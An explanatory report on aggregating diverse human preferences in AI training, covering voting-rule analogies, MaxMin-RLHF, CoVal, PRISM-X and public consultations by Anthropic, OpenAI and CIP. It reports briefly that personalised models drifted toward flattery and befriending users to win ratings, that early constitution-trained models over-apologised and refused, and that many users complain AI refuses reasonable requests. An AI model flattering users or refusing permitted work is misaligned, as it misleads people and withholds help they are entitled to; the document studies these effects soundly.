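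Many developers replace people's individual choices with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues note that this produces a different voting rule, Copeland, which counts the head-to-head contests each response wins. X wins both of its contests at 60% and at 80%, so a step that looks like routine data cleaning can reverse the result.

None of these rules measures how much people care. Suppose the secular group gets a benefit of 10 from X, 8 from Y and 0 from Z, while the religious group gets 0 from X, 10 from Y and 5 from Z. When 80% of people are secular, X gives an average benefit of 0.8 × 10 = 8, and Y gives 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 10 = 8.4. Y has the higher average because switching from X to Y loses each secular person only 2 but gains each religious person 10. Y is also best for the worse-off group, which gets 8 under Y and 0 under X or Z.

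| Counting rule | Winner if 60% are secular | Winner if 80% are secular |
|---|---|---|
| Majority's choice in each pair (Copeland) | X | X |
| Ordinary preference training (Borda) | Y | X |
| Highest average benefit | Y | Y |
| Highest benefit for the worst-off group | Y | Y |

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more practical example. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less often. Most students gain slightly, but poorer students may not learn how they could afford to go. They also prove that no method using only comparisons can always identify the response with the highest average benefit.

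A Borda result depends on which options are available, so a narrow set of responses can distort it even when people's preferences are clear. Suppose 80% of people are secular, and a model writes four nearly identical prayers instead of one. Everybody prefers Y to each prayer, so Y's score rises to (0.2 + 4 × 1) / 5, or 84%, while X stays at 80%. Y now wins, although nobody's preferences have changed.

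Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that are similar to others, but someone must decide how similar they have to be. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in another training method. With some patterns of preference, changing how often each response appears in the comparisons could move the majority's favourite to any rank except last. A model that also writes the responses for its own next round of training may end up concentrating on very few of them.

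People can also manipulate a Borda count by lying about their preferences. If the secular group made up 60% of the people, its members could pretend to prefer the prayer to Y. Y's score would fall from 70% to 40%, and X would win with 60%. Paid labellers who don't know how others will answer have little reason to lie in this way, but an organised group of users might try it with a public feedback button.

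The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each response any score. Real reward models must also score new responses, so changing one score usually changes others. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that some simple reward models can rank a response below one that every labeller likes less. The Borda count therefore describes real training only approximately.

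Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of scores for each response, so that developers can treat a wide range as a sign that people may disagree. They tested this on Anthropic's early data, in which some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The method detected this mixture without any information about it. An ordinary reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on 25% of prompts designed to defeat safety training. Penalising responses with uncertain scores cut this to 13% in the best version, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The disagreement in this test came from two sets of instructions, so the method may work less well on differences between cultures.

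### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training with a reward model.

The developer first decides how many groups to look for and starts with one reward model for each. An algorithm assigns each labeller to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, then refits each model to the choices of its assigned labellers. It repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. During the final training, the developer repeatedly checks which group's reward is lowest and adjusts the language model to raise that reward.

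In one test, 80% of the simulated labellers wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. This was an easy case because the two preferences didn't conflict.

A larger test used GPT-4 to imitate two groups of labellers with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, an ordinary reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When that group was outnumbered ten to one, accuracy fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. MaxMin-RLHF sorted all the labellers into the correct groups, and GPT-4, judging by the second group's standards, rated its responses better than the original model's 60% of the time. With ordinary training, the figure was 52% when the groups were equal and 45% when the second group was outnumbered. With only 50 test questions,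 differences of this size could be due to chance, although the minority also did better under MaxMin-RLHF in two other pairs of groups.

Simulated labellers are a weak substitute for real ones. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o simulate each of several hundred real people and compare four models. It chose the same favourite as the real person 32% of the time when it held its own conversations and 40% when it read the person's conversations, compared with 25% by chance. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

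To use MaxMin-RLHF, a developer has to know who made each comparison, but many datasets don't record this. The developer also has to choose how many groups to divide the labellers into. With two groups, the algorithm might separate secular labellers from religious ones and put Hindus and Muslims together. If the developer chose 50, it might put a few careless labellers in their own group, as if they shared a culture.

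A deeper problem is that the method compares one group's reward with another's. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the gaps between scores, so subtracting 10 from all of one group's scores changes none of its predicted choices. In the grief example, this would change the secular group's scores to 0 for X, −2 for Y and −10 for Z, while the religious group's scores would stay at 0, 10 and 5. The lowest score would then be 0 under X and −2 under Y, so the rule that protects the worst-off group would switch from Y to X. A developer therefore needs a way to put the groups on a common scale. One option is to ask people how badly each response would affect them, but some people will exaggerate.

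Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can reveal what different kinds of people prefer. This would at least help a developer tell an indifferent population from a bitterly divided one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists MaxMin-RLHF among several methods that make the counting rule explicit, but cautions that some links between these methods and voting theory are not yet settled practice.

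### Recording people's reasons

In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people what they wanted from a response as well as which one they preferred. Participants saw conversations on subjects such as religion, politics and discrimination. They ranked four responses to each prompt, rated six suggested criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add their own criteria. After removing unusable entries, OpenAI had around 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

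OpenAI published two versions of CoVal. CoVal-full keeps the criteria even when they conflict, averaging about 15 per prompt. CoVal-core keeps up to four highly rated criteria that are compatible with one another. Language models helped merge and select these criteria, and people reviewed the results.

One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny (marriage to several wives) in rural Senegal. In the full version, one criterion requires the model to avoid moral or religious commentary unless asked, while another requires it to explain the Islamic context. The core version requires a neutral tone, cited economic advantages, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. It omits the Islamic context, so a developer who saw only this version wouldn't know anyone had asked for it.

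A developer who wants a single score from the full version also needs a counting rule. OpenAI multiplied each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion rated by 16 people counts twice as much as one with the same average from a single person. Participants did not see criteria that others had written, so each participant-written criterion had only one rating and received the lowest possible weight.

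To test the scores, OpenAI had a language model rewrite the response that the first participants had ranked highest. One rewrite followed some of the criteria, and the other aimed only to be clearer and more helpful. OpenAI then asked 982 people, including 297 newcomers, to rank the original and the two rewrites for up to 20 prompts each. Scores from CoVal-full and CoVal-core both correctly predicted a person's preference between two responses a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They predicted the crowd's average ranking better, ordering 75% of pairs correctly with the full version and 76% with the core.

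These results suggest that the core version loses little information about the crowd's average preferences, but they don't show that it preserves minority views. OpenAI built the crowd's ranking by averaging each response's position in people's individual rankings (a Borda count), so a score that captured only the dominant view could do well on this test. OpenAI acknowledges that the core version often reflects its participants' dominant perspectives, and that any single score builds in a particular compromise when people are split.

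The full version is still useful because it lets outsiders inspect that compromise. In one case, a parent wants help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay, and one core criterion is whether the model affirms that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones. Someone who objects to that criterion can remove it and see how the models' scores change.

### One default or several?

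A developer may not need a single winner, because it could build several defaults for people to choose from or adapt a model to each user.

PRISM-X is the best test so far of how much personalisation helps. Kirk and colleagues invited back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries, two years after they first rated models. The team had trained one copy of a small Llama model on everyone's pooled ratings and another to adapt to each person's own ratings. A third model received a written description of the user. Participants compared these with the unmodified model without knowing which was which.

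| Model | Chosen as best after the first reply | Average rating, compared with the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to adapt to each person | 31.8% | 5.8 points higher |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | 4.3 points higher |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | 3.6 points lower |

Most of the improvement came from training on a varied group of people, and adapting to the individual added only about 1.5 points out of 100. The description of the user seems to have hurt mainly because it led to shorter replies. Personalisation might have helped more if the original responses had differed more, though Kirk and colleagues did not test this. A model can't learn from someone's ratings that she wants religious comfort if none of the responses she rated offered any.

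Replies from both trained models also contained more flattery and more attempts to befriend people. Participants rated such replies higher, even after accounting for length. A model that adapts to what each person rewards could therefore tell people what they like to hear, and Halpern and colleagues warn that it could also reinforce their existing opinions.

Participants found personalisation more acceptable when it was based on their stated preferences or ratings than when it was based on guesses from their background, chat history or psychological traits. The average acceptability scores were 74 and 53 out of 100, respectively. This is a good reason to let people choose a default rather than assign them one by nationality.

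Assigning defaults by group can also harm the people it is meant to help. In the grief example with 80% secular people, giving everyone Y produces an average benefit of 8.4. Giving X to secular users and Y to religious ones would raise the average to 10 if the system never misjudged which group a user belonged to. Religious users can't gain from this change, because they already get their favourite reply when everyone gets Y. If the system misjudged 10% of each group, the overall average would still be about 9.6, but the religious group's average would fall from 10 to 9.

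Having several defaults makes most sense where a choice mainly affects the user, such as how formal a reply is or whether it mentions God. It makes less sense for questions of fact. One PRISM participant dismissed accurate answers about COVID vaccines as propaganda, and a chatbot that adapted to this view could endanger the participant and other people. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale favour exploring models that fit different value systems, but they also cite a proposal for "personalisation within bounds", in which a community's rules limit what each user can change.

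A shared default would still matter, because some people will never change their settings. The default should probably be a reply like Y, which few people strongly dislike, even if another reply has more enthusiastic supporters. The company also decides which alternatives to build and test. If it chooses them by revenue, it may offer several styles for American professionals before it offers one that works well for farmers in Malawi.

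## What have public consultations by AI companies changed?

Since 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI have asked members of the public how their models should behave. Outsiders can trace only small changes to these consultations: one principle about disability in the rules for Claude 3, and some amendments to OpenAI's Model Spec. Many more people have told Anthropic about their hopes and fears for AI, but they did not propose or vote on any rules. In every case, company staff decided what to do with the answers.

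### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that runs public consultations about technology, asked Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot. The team recruited 1,002 adults through a survey company and matched them to the US population by age, gender, income and region, but the company's tools did not allow matching by race (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*).

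To qualify, people had to say they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it. In pilots without this filter, participants were confused and wrote off-topic statements. The team assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But far fewer people discuss a technology than have heard of it, so the filter probably excluded many who take little interest in AI but will still be affected by it.

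Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The organisers supplied 21 example statements, and participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. CIP then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything this kind of training could not put into effect, which left 275. Participants could therefore influence how the chatbot talked but not who could use it. For example, according to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, one rejected statement proposed keeping AI away from people with criminal records.

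Polis also groups people who vote alike. It found two groups, with about two-thirds of participants in the larger one. The team ranked statements by a measure called group-aware consensus:

consensus = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree with a statement. Overall support is about 83%, but the consensus score is only 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. The team worked down the ranking until it had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so only the second statement would have passed.

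*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, describes this process as a step towards more democratic alignment but warns that it is a kind of majority rule. The formula partly addresses this, because the smaller group can block what the larger one wants, but it doesn't protect a minority spread across both groups. If 10% of each group firmly reject a statement and everyone else agrees with it, the score is 0.81 and the statement passes.

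The scores were also imprecise. Even if all the votes had been cast on the 275 remaining statements, each would have received about 140 on average, with roughly 50 from the smaller group. At 85% support, 50 votes give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so chance probably determined whether many statements near the cut-off passed it.

A consensus rule also drops the questions people most need decided. The public constitution left out a statement that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences, and another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare, because neither won enough support in both groups. A chatbot still has to answer questions about taxes or vaccine mandates, and its answers will depend on the rest of its training.

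### What the public's rules did to the model

About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It was also more likely than Anthropic's to describe good behaviour to encourage rather than bad behaviour to avoid.

Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, so any systematic difference between the models should come from the rules. The two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful. Their harmlessness ratings differed by a barely detectable amount, equivalent to one model winning about 53% of comparisons.

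The clearest difference was on a test of social stereotypes, where the model trained on the public's rules showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability and physical appearance. Anthropic describes the improvement as clear but small. The models also responded differently to some controversial prompts. For example, when the team asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer.

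With the public's rules, the model's answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of every American political group, from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion. People had asked for an impartial assistant, and one that declines to give opinions won't match any group's survey answers. A developer who looked only at similarity would have concluded that consulting the public had failed.

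These tests may understate what the public's principles could do. Anthropic trained both models on the same prompts, and later called this a likely mistake because some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts. None of the tests directly measured whether a model followed its constitution. The team also let the model choose between conflicting principles.

The public's model was only a research model, but one idea reached Anthropic's main product. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle from this research that encouraged respect for disability rights. The principle suited Anthropic because it was popular, similar principles were associated with less bias in the experiment, and it didn't conflict with anything the company wanted. Its addition doesn't show what Anthropic would have done with a popular principle it disliked.

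Because the panel was American, it also could not tell Anthropic what people in other countries would accept. Pourdavood later tested Claude and found that its survey answers differed most from those of people in countries such as Libya and Pakistan, which had no one on the panel.

### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and the rest lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. Participants had to be able to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

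Each participant looked at 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, without reading the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models. As in OpenAI's CoVal dataset, they ranked four responses to each prompt, explained their rankings and rated possible criteria for a good answer. OpenAI had three of the responses written to cover different realistic opinions, and its GPT-4o model wrote the fourth.

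OpenAI compared people's choices with the Model Spec by having a reasoning model read the Spec and rank the same responses. People agreed with this model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement rate is weaker evidence of public support for the Model Spec than it seems. If OpenAI was counting pairs of responses, random rankings would have agreed half the time. The Spec also leaves room for interpretation, and the model interpreting it had already been trained on human preferences, so it might have agreed with people fairly often even without the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced the rankings and that a different model might have given different results.

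OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed amendments. In one, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new wording and checked whether that wording brought the rankings closer to people's choices. In the other, a researcher read people's answers and drafted changes, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported the changes. The researcher noticed some things that the automated method missed, such as the importance people would place on indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher can read only so many answers, so this method would be hard to use with a much larger group.

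### Which changes did OpenAI accept?

OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of the proposals for the next version of the Model Spec, postponed others, and rejected the rest on principle or as impractical. Some proposals only clarified existing rules, while others would have changed a principle. OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes to its highest-ranking rules, which users and the businesses that build on its models cannot override.

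Judging by the reasons OpenAI gave, the two areas that stood out among the changes it declined to make for now were probably targeted political persuasion and erotica. Participants had judged each prompt on its own, without weighing risks such as mass manipulation, harm to children or users' emotional reliance on a chatbot. The reviewers also asked whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended and whether a rule would work in practice.

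These are good reasons for caution. A person may see nothing wrong with a chatbot writing one leaflet aimed at young farmers but feel differently about a campaign that sends a million people messages tailored to their individual fears. The study didn't include a question about that kind of campaign.

OpenAI could have explained the wider risks to participants and asked them again. It also did not show them the final proposals, so it doesn't know whether the amendments match what participants meant. The reviewers guessed what people would want if they knew more, and they may have been right.

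The study looked for preferences that participants shared, much as Collective Constitutional AI had looked for consensus. OpenAI acknowledges that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone, and it leaves those disagreements to future research, so its staff will have to settle them in the meantime.

### Interviews with 80,508 Claude users

Anthropic has since heard from far more people, but about broader subjects. For one week in December 2025, it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Claude asked what they would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had already brought this closer, and how AI's development might go against their values. Other copies of Claude then sorted the answers into categories.

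The most common hope was to do better work by handing routine tasks to AI (19%), and the most common worry was that AI is unreliable (27%). Help with learning was the main hope for 14% of people in Central Asia and 13% in South Asia, compared with 8% worldwide. People in Africa were among the most likely to want help starting a business, often because they had little access to funding.

The worldwide percentages mostly reflect people in richer regions, because Anthropic did not weight the sample to match the world's population.

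| Region | Interviews (rounded) | Share of all interviews |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 23,000 | 29% |
| Western Europe | 15,000 | 19% |
| East Asia | 10,000 | 12% |
| Southern and Eastern Europe | 9,000 | 11% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8,000 | 10% |
| South Asia | 5,000 | 6% |
| Southeast Asia | 3,000 | 4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2,000 | 2–3% |
| Oceania | 2,000 | 2–3% |
| Middle East | 2,000 | 2–3% |
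| North Africa | 1,000 | 1% |
| Central Asia | Under 500 | Under 1% |

Half the interviews came from North America, Western Europe and Oceania, which have less than a tenth of the world's people. Someone in North America was about 30 to 50 times as likely to take part as someone in sub-Saharan Africa.

Everyone interviewed had already chosen to use Claude. Anthropic notes that this probably made the answers more positive, as did asking about hopes before fears. The interviews probably also missed people who had given up on chatbots because the software understood their language poorly.

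Some of the answers do concern how a chatbot should behave, but they express opposing concerns. About 12% of people worried that AI is too restricted, for example because it refuses reasonable requests, while 11% worried that it is too agreeable and encourages delusions. A developer could respond to both by making a model less cautious about which subjects it discusses and more willing to disagree with users. The interviews can't show how far to take either change, because nobody had to choose between specific rules.

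Anthropic says the interviews inform how it builds Claude. It names follow-up research on users' wellbeing and work with scientists and non-profits, but does not identify any rule it changed because of the interviews. On its *Societal Impacts* page, the company says more generally that its research leads to changes in Claude's behaviour, tests and products. That may be true of these interviews, but outsiders cannot trace an interview answer to a specific change.

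### A survey of Americans

The interviews left out people who don't use Claude, so a separate survey is a better guide to American opinion. Anthropic (2026) published the first results of its Public Record, for which YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. YouGov set quotas within each state and weighted the answers by state, age, gender, education and ethnicity. The national margin of error is 0.6 percentage points, but this doesn't include errors from leaving out people who are offline or never join survey panels.

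Only 15% of respondents said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The federal government and international bodies each got 20%, and independent experts got 43%. About 71% of respondents wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. When people chose the three best ways to make AI benefit humanity, 47% included making companies legally liable for harm.

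Anthropic responded by pointing to its policy proposals, which include mandatory safety testing by independent organisations and government power to block dangerous systems. It called the proposals relevant to the findings but did not say that the survey had led to them. Few of the survey's questions were about how Claude should talk to people, so Anthropic could hardly have learned from the answers which of Claude's rules to change. The survey is more useful as evidence about who should write those rules, and most Americans apparently don't trust AI companies to do it alone.

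### Did Global Dialogues survey a representative sample of the world?

Since its work with Anthropic, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) has run its own consultations, called Global Dialogues. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* reports on seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. CIP says it puts its questions to "a representative sample of the globe" every other month.

Each round recruits about 1,000 people through Prolific, the paid research website that the PRISM team also used. The discussion takes place on the online platform Remesh. As *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) explains, participants first learn about an issue, then answer open questions in writing, judge one another's answers and consider a selection that represents different views. This gives them more chance to think than an ordinary survey does.

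A thorough check of the sample comes from inside CIP. Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, describes the recruitment as purposive sampling, which means that organisers pick participants to fill certain categories and don't draw them at random from the population. His index measures how closely a sample matches the world:

index = 1 − ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

Here p₁ is the first group's share of the sample and q₁ is its share of the world's population. If half the world lived in cities but 80% of a sample did, the index would be 1 − ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.7, because matching the world would require replacing 30% of the sample with people who live outside cities.

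| What Hadfield compared with the world's population | Average index over seven rounds |
|---|---|
| Gender | 0.99 |
| Continent | 0.83 |
| Country | 0.60 |
| Country and religion | 0.50 |
| Country and urban or rural home | 0.42 |
| Country, gender and age | 0.34 |

The sample therefore matches the world almost perfectly by gender and fairly well by continent, but poorly by country. The country score is less bad than it looks, because even an ideal sample of 1,000, divided into so many small groups, could score only 0.79. The World Values Survey, which uses random sampling within countries, averages about 0.20 on the same measure because each round covers fewer countries. Sample size explains less of the shortfall in the score for urban and rural homes, where an ideal sample could reach 0.95. Hadfield attributes that gap to online surveys reaching too few rural people.

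Hadfield calculates that weighting a typical round by country, gender and age would cut its effective sample size from about 1,000 to 189, for a margin of error of around 7 percentage points. Weighting by country and urban or rural home would cut it to about 96. Neither calculation accounts for how people who earn money on a research website differ from their neighbours.

At least one published result can't be true of the whole world. CIP reports that 67% of people use AI for emotional support at least once a month. About 24% of the world's people are offline, and few of them can use a chatbot. Even if everyone online behaved like the sample, the worldwide figure would be about 51%. The result describes Prolific members in many countries, and CIP would be more accurate if it said so.

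The project is still valuable. CIP publishes its data, consults people in far more countries than OpenAI did, and employs the researcher who measured its shortcomings. CIP's *Global Dialogues* says the project aims to steer model development and AI policy. But CIP doesn't control a major model, so it can only try to persuade the companies and governments that make those decisions.

| Project | Who could take part | Subject | Who decided what to do | Known result |
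|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 US adults who followed AI news | Rules for a chatbot | Anthropic and CIP | A research model, then one principle for Claude 3 |
| Collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 readers of English in 19 countries | Which responses are best | OpenAI | Some amendments to the Model Spec |
| Claude interviews, 2025 | Anyone with a Claude.ai account; 80,508 did | Hopes and fears for AI | Anthropic | More research; no named rule change |
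| Anthropic Public Record, 2025 | 51,993 members of a US survey panel | Hopes, fears, trust and regulation | Anthropic | Baseline for later surveys; no named rule change |
| Global Dialogues, seven rounds | About 1,000 Prolific members per round | Use of AI, trust and its effects | Any company or government that chooses to respond | Public data |

### Who wrote the rules now in force?

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles for Claude with a much longer constitution. Amanda Askell, who leads the company's work on Claude's character, wrote most of it. Joe Carlsmith wrote large parts of many sections, and three other senior people at Anthropic made significant contributions. *Claude's Constitution* also thanks more than 30 other colleagues for feedback, including several who had worked on Collective Constitutional AI. Claude models commented on drafts and supplied some first-draft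 text.

The acknowledgements list 17 outside commenters, including legal scholars, philosophers, AI safety researchers and, as Willison (2026) noted, two members of the Catholic clergy. The acknowledgements do not mention a public panel. Anthropic said in its announcement that it will probably keep seeking advice from experts in law, philosophy, theology, psychology and other fields, and that it hopes an outside community will develop to criticise such documents.

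Askell and Carlsmith write in the constitution that Anthropic would like to develop "more formal mechanisms" for finding out whether Claude agrees with it. But the announcement contains no promise of a formal procedure through which Claude's users could object to the constitution.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can propose changes to the Model Spec, dozens of employees have contributed text, and a group from across the company approves the final version. OpenAI says it has made many changes in response to feedback forms, published criticism and projects to gather "democratic inputs". OpenAI therefore gives the public more ways to suggest changes than Anthropic describes for its constitution, but employees decide which to accept.

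### Does being consulted make the rules legitimate?

Critics can fairly object that consulting people without giving them a share in the decision gives a company's rules little legitimacy. The company chooses whom to ask, what to ask them and which answers to use. It can advertise any support for its plans and go ahead despite opposition. In terms of the roles Coyne describes for labellers, participants in these projects supplied evidence about what the public wants but had no authority to decide.

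The project teams recognised this danger. Huang and colleagues wrote that they took seriously the responsibility of invoking democratic legitimacy, and they avoided claiming that their participants expressed the will of the American public. OpenAI worried that a process with many automated steps might not be legitimate enough because people would find it hard to understand.

The word "constitution" makes the problem more visible, because citizens usually expect a say in a document with that name. *Examining Constitutional AI*, by Skeadas and three co-authors, discusses the implications of the name and recommends that Anthropic cite international human rights law. Doing so would tie the constitution to standards many governments have endorsed, though not to the views of Claude's users. Askell and Carlsmith anticipate the worry about the name and explain that they mean something closer to a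 person's constitution, or fundamental nature, than to a rigid legal document.

The public also needs to understand the rules before it can object to them. Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude and chose precision over accessibility, whereas the Americans it consulted in 2023 had asked for a chatbot's answers to be clear, concise and easy to understand. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, in an article excerpted on the University of Oxford's website, argues that if Anthropic thinks the constitution is inaccessible to the public, it should have published a version better suited to them.

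The companies have several reasons for keeping the final say. One is that participants see individual conversations and may not consider harms that appear only when millions of people use a model. Another is that a panel's sensible rules can still produce a bad model if nobody adjusts the training. Anthropic's first attempts at training on both constitutions produced models that apologised for being harmful when someone typed "hey", and the company doubted that its team could have fixed such problems without the method's original developers.

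OpenAI also argues that it leaves many decisions to users. Most of the Model Spec's rules are defaults that people can change, and the company says it keeps fixed rules mainly for serious risks. This reduces how much OpenAI imposes on users, although few of them may know which defaults they can change. Being able to change defaults does not help people affected by someone else's use of a model.

The companies could add that none of these panels had a good claim to decide for everyone. A vote by 1,000 Americans, or by 1,000 readers of English, would give those people power over users in Bangladesh who had no part in choosing them. This is a good reason not to obey the panels assembled so far, but it does little to support letting a few dozen employees decide, since nobody in Bangladesh chose them either.

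These reasons justify a veto better than they justify complete control. A company that knows about a danger the public has overlooked needs to be able to refuse a change, but not to ignore it without explanation. It could promise in advance to adopt any proposal that wins broad support unless it publishes a specific reason for refusing, and then ask the participants whether the reason persuades them. OpenAI came closest to this when it gave some reasons for holding changes back, but it had promised nothing beforehand and did not go back to the participants.

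In the 2023 experiment, Anthropic's model did as well on most tests with the public's rules as with the company's own, which suggests that sharing decisions need not make a model worse. But the experiment used only rules that both groups of Americans largely agreed on. No company has yet tested what happens when the public firmly supports a rule that the company opposes, which is when the company would give up the most by sharing power.

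## How can people in poorer countries be included?

AI companies have mostly consulted people who are online, read English or already use a chatbot. Survey organisations have spent decades reaching everyone else, usually by sending interviewers to their homes. But people who are interviewed have no say over the questions or how their answers are used, so some projects also let people write tests for AI models or adapt the models to their own country.

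### Surveys at home and by phone

Afrobarometer, a research network based in Ghana, asks people across Africa about politics, public services and the economy. Its *Africans want elections but don't trust commissions* (2026) draws on 50,961 interviews in 38 countries from the network's tenth round of surveys. Interviewers visit people and read out the questions, so nobody needs internet access, a phone or the ability to read to take part.

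A standard survey covers 1,200 adults, eight in each of 150 small areas. Afrobarometer's *Round 9 Survey Manual* (2022) and Afrobarometer's *Sampling principles and weighting* explain how it gets from a whole country to one respondent:

1. A local research partner divides the country into regions, and each region into urban and rural parts. It gives each part its share of the 150 areas. If 10% of adults live in the towns of one province, those towns get 15 areas.
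2. The partner draws the areas at random from the census, giving an area with twice as many people twice the chance. In large countries, it may first draw a rural district and then two areas inside it, which saves travel.
3. It picks a random starting point in each area. Houses often have no numbers, so the supervisor begins at the nearest landmark, such as a school or water source, as field manager Edem Selormey explains.
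4. Four interviewers walk away from the landmark in four directions, counting households. In the 2014 survey described in Afrobarometer's *The Quality of Democracy and Governance in Lesotho*, they stopped at the fifth household and then at every tenth.
5. Interviewers alternate between men and women from one household to the next. The interviewer lists the adults who live there, and a tablet picks one at random. If that person is out, the interviewer tries again later before moving to another household.

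The second step favours areas with more people, but interviewers then speak to only eight people in each area, however large it is. If N adults live in the country and n live in a particular area, each adult's chance of an interview is roughly

150 × (n / N) × (8 / n) = 1,200 / N

The size of the area cancels out, so a herder in a small settlement has about the same chance of being chosen as a banker in a crowded suburb. Because interviewers choose one adult per household, someone who lives alone has a better chance than someone who shares a home with five other adults, but Afrobarometer can correct for this by weighting.

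The World Values Survey's *Methodology & Field Instructions* for Rwanda describes a similar random walk. Such surveys therefore reach people whom AI companies rarely consult, and researchers use the results to judge whether a model's answers resemble those of a country's people.

Language is harder to handle. Afrobarometer aims to translate its questions for every language group that makes up at least 5% of the sample, but it recommends no more than six translations per country. Speakers of smaller languages usually have to answer in another language. Afrobarometer suggests hiring local radio journalists as translators because they know everyday speech. A second team that hasn't seen the original translates each version back, and the two teams discuss any differences.

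A random sample will also contain few members of a small minority. Survey organisers can deliberately interview more of them, which is called oversampling. Afrobarometer has done this in the Tuareg regions of Mali and in north-eastern Kenya. In a survey of 1,200 people, a group with 5% of the population would normally supply about 60 respondents, so the margin of error for that group would be about 13 percentage points. With 300 respondents, it would fall below 6. The group's answers are then weighted to count for 5% of the national result. If the total stays at 1,200, the national margin of error rises only from about 2.8 to 3.1 points.

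Random selection can't include people interviewers can't visit. Afrobarometer's *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026) explains that Niger's military government prevented a survey there, and that conflict made a representative one impossible in Ethiopia. In Burkina Faso, so many people had fled their homes that Afrobarometer could not combine the results with those from other countries. The standard sample also leaves out non-citizens, so it misses most refugees.

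Phone surveys can reach people in some poorer countries. In late 2025, Afrobarometer interviewers dialed random numbers in Zimbabwe to ask about presidential term limits. They aimed for 1,200 responses and finished in 12 days. But a phone survey misses people without phones, and a woman who borrows her husband's phone may not speak freely.

Automated voice interviews could lower the cost further, because software would ask the questions and record the answers. They would suit people who can't read, but speech recognition tends to work worst in languages with few recordings to train on, so the system would incorrectly record the answers of many of the people it was meant to include. A developer could test the system by having human interviewers repeat some of the interviews in each language.

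### What a survey in one country might cost

A developer that wants to know how people in Malawi would like a chatbot to behave could hire a local partner and copy Afrobarometer's standard survey design, which samples 150 areas. More than four-fifths of Malawians live in the countryside, so at least 120 of those areas would be rural. The survey might need to be translated only into Chichewa, Chitumbuka and Chiyao.

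Afrobarometer spent about $4.1 million on in-person data collection in 2024 and 2025. That is about $80 for each of its 50,961 interviews, or slightly less if three extra surveys from the same period are counted. With training, travel and the network's survey staff included, the cost is about $200 per interview.

| Part of the design | Estimate for Malawi |
|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,200 adults, eight in each of 150 areas |
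| Languages | English and three translations |
| Field staff | 16 interviewers and four supervisors |
| Time | Five days of training and about three weeks of interviews |
| Cost of fieldwork | About $96,000 |
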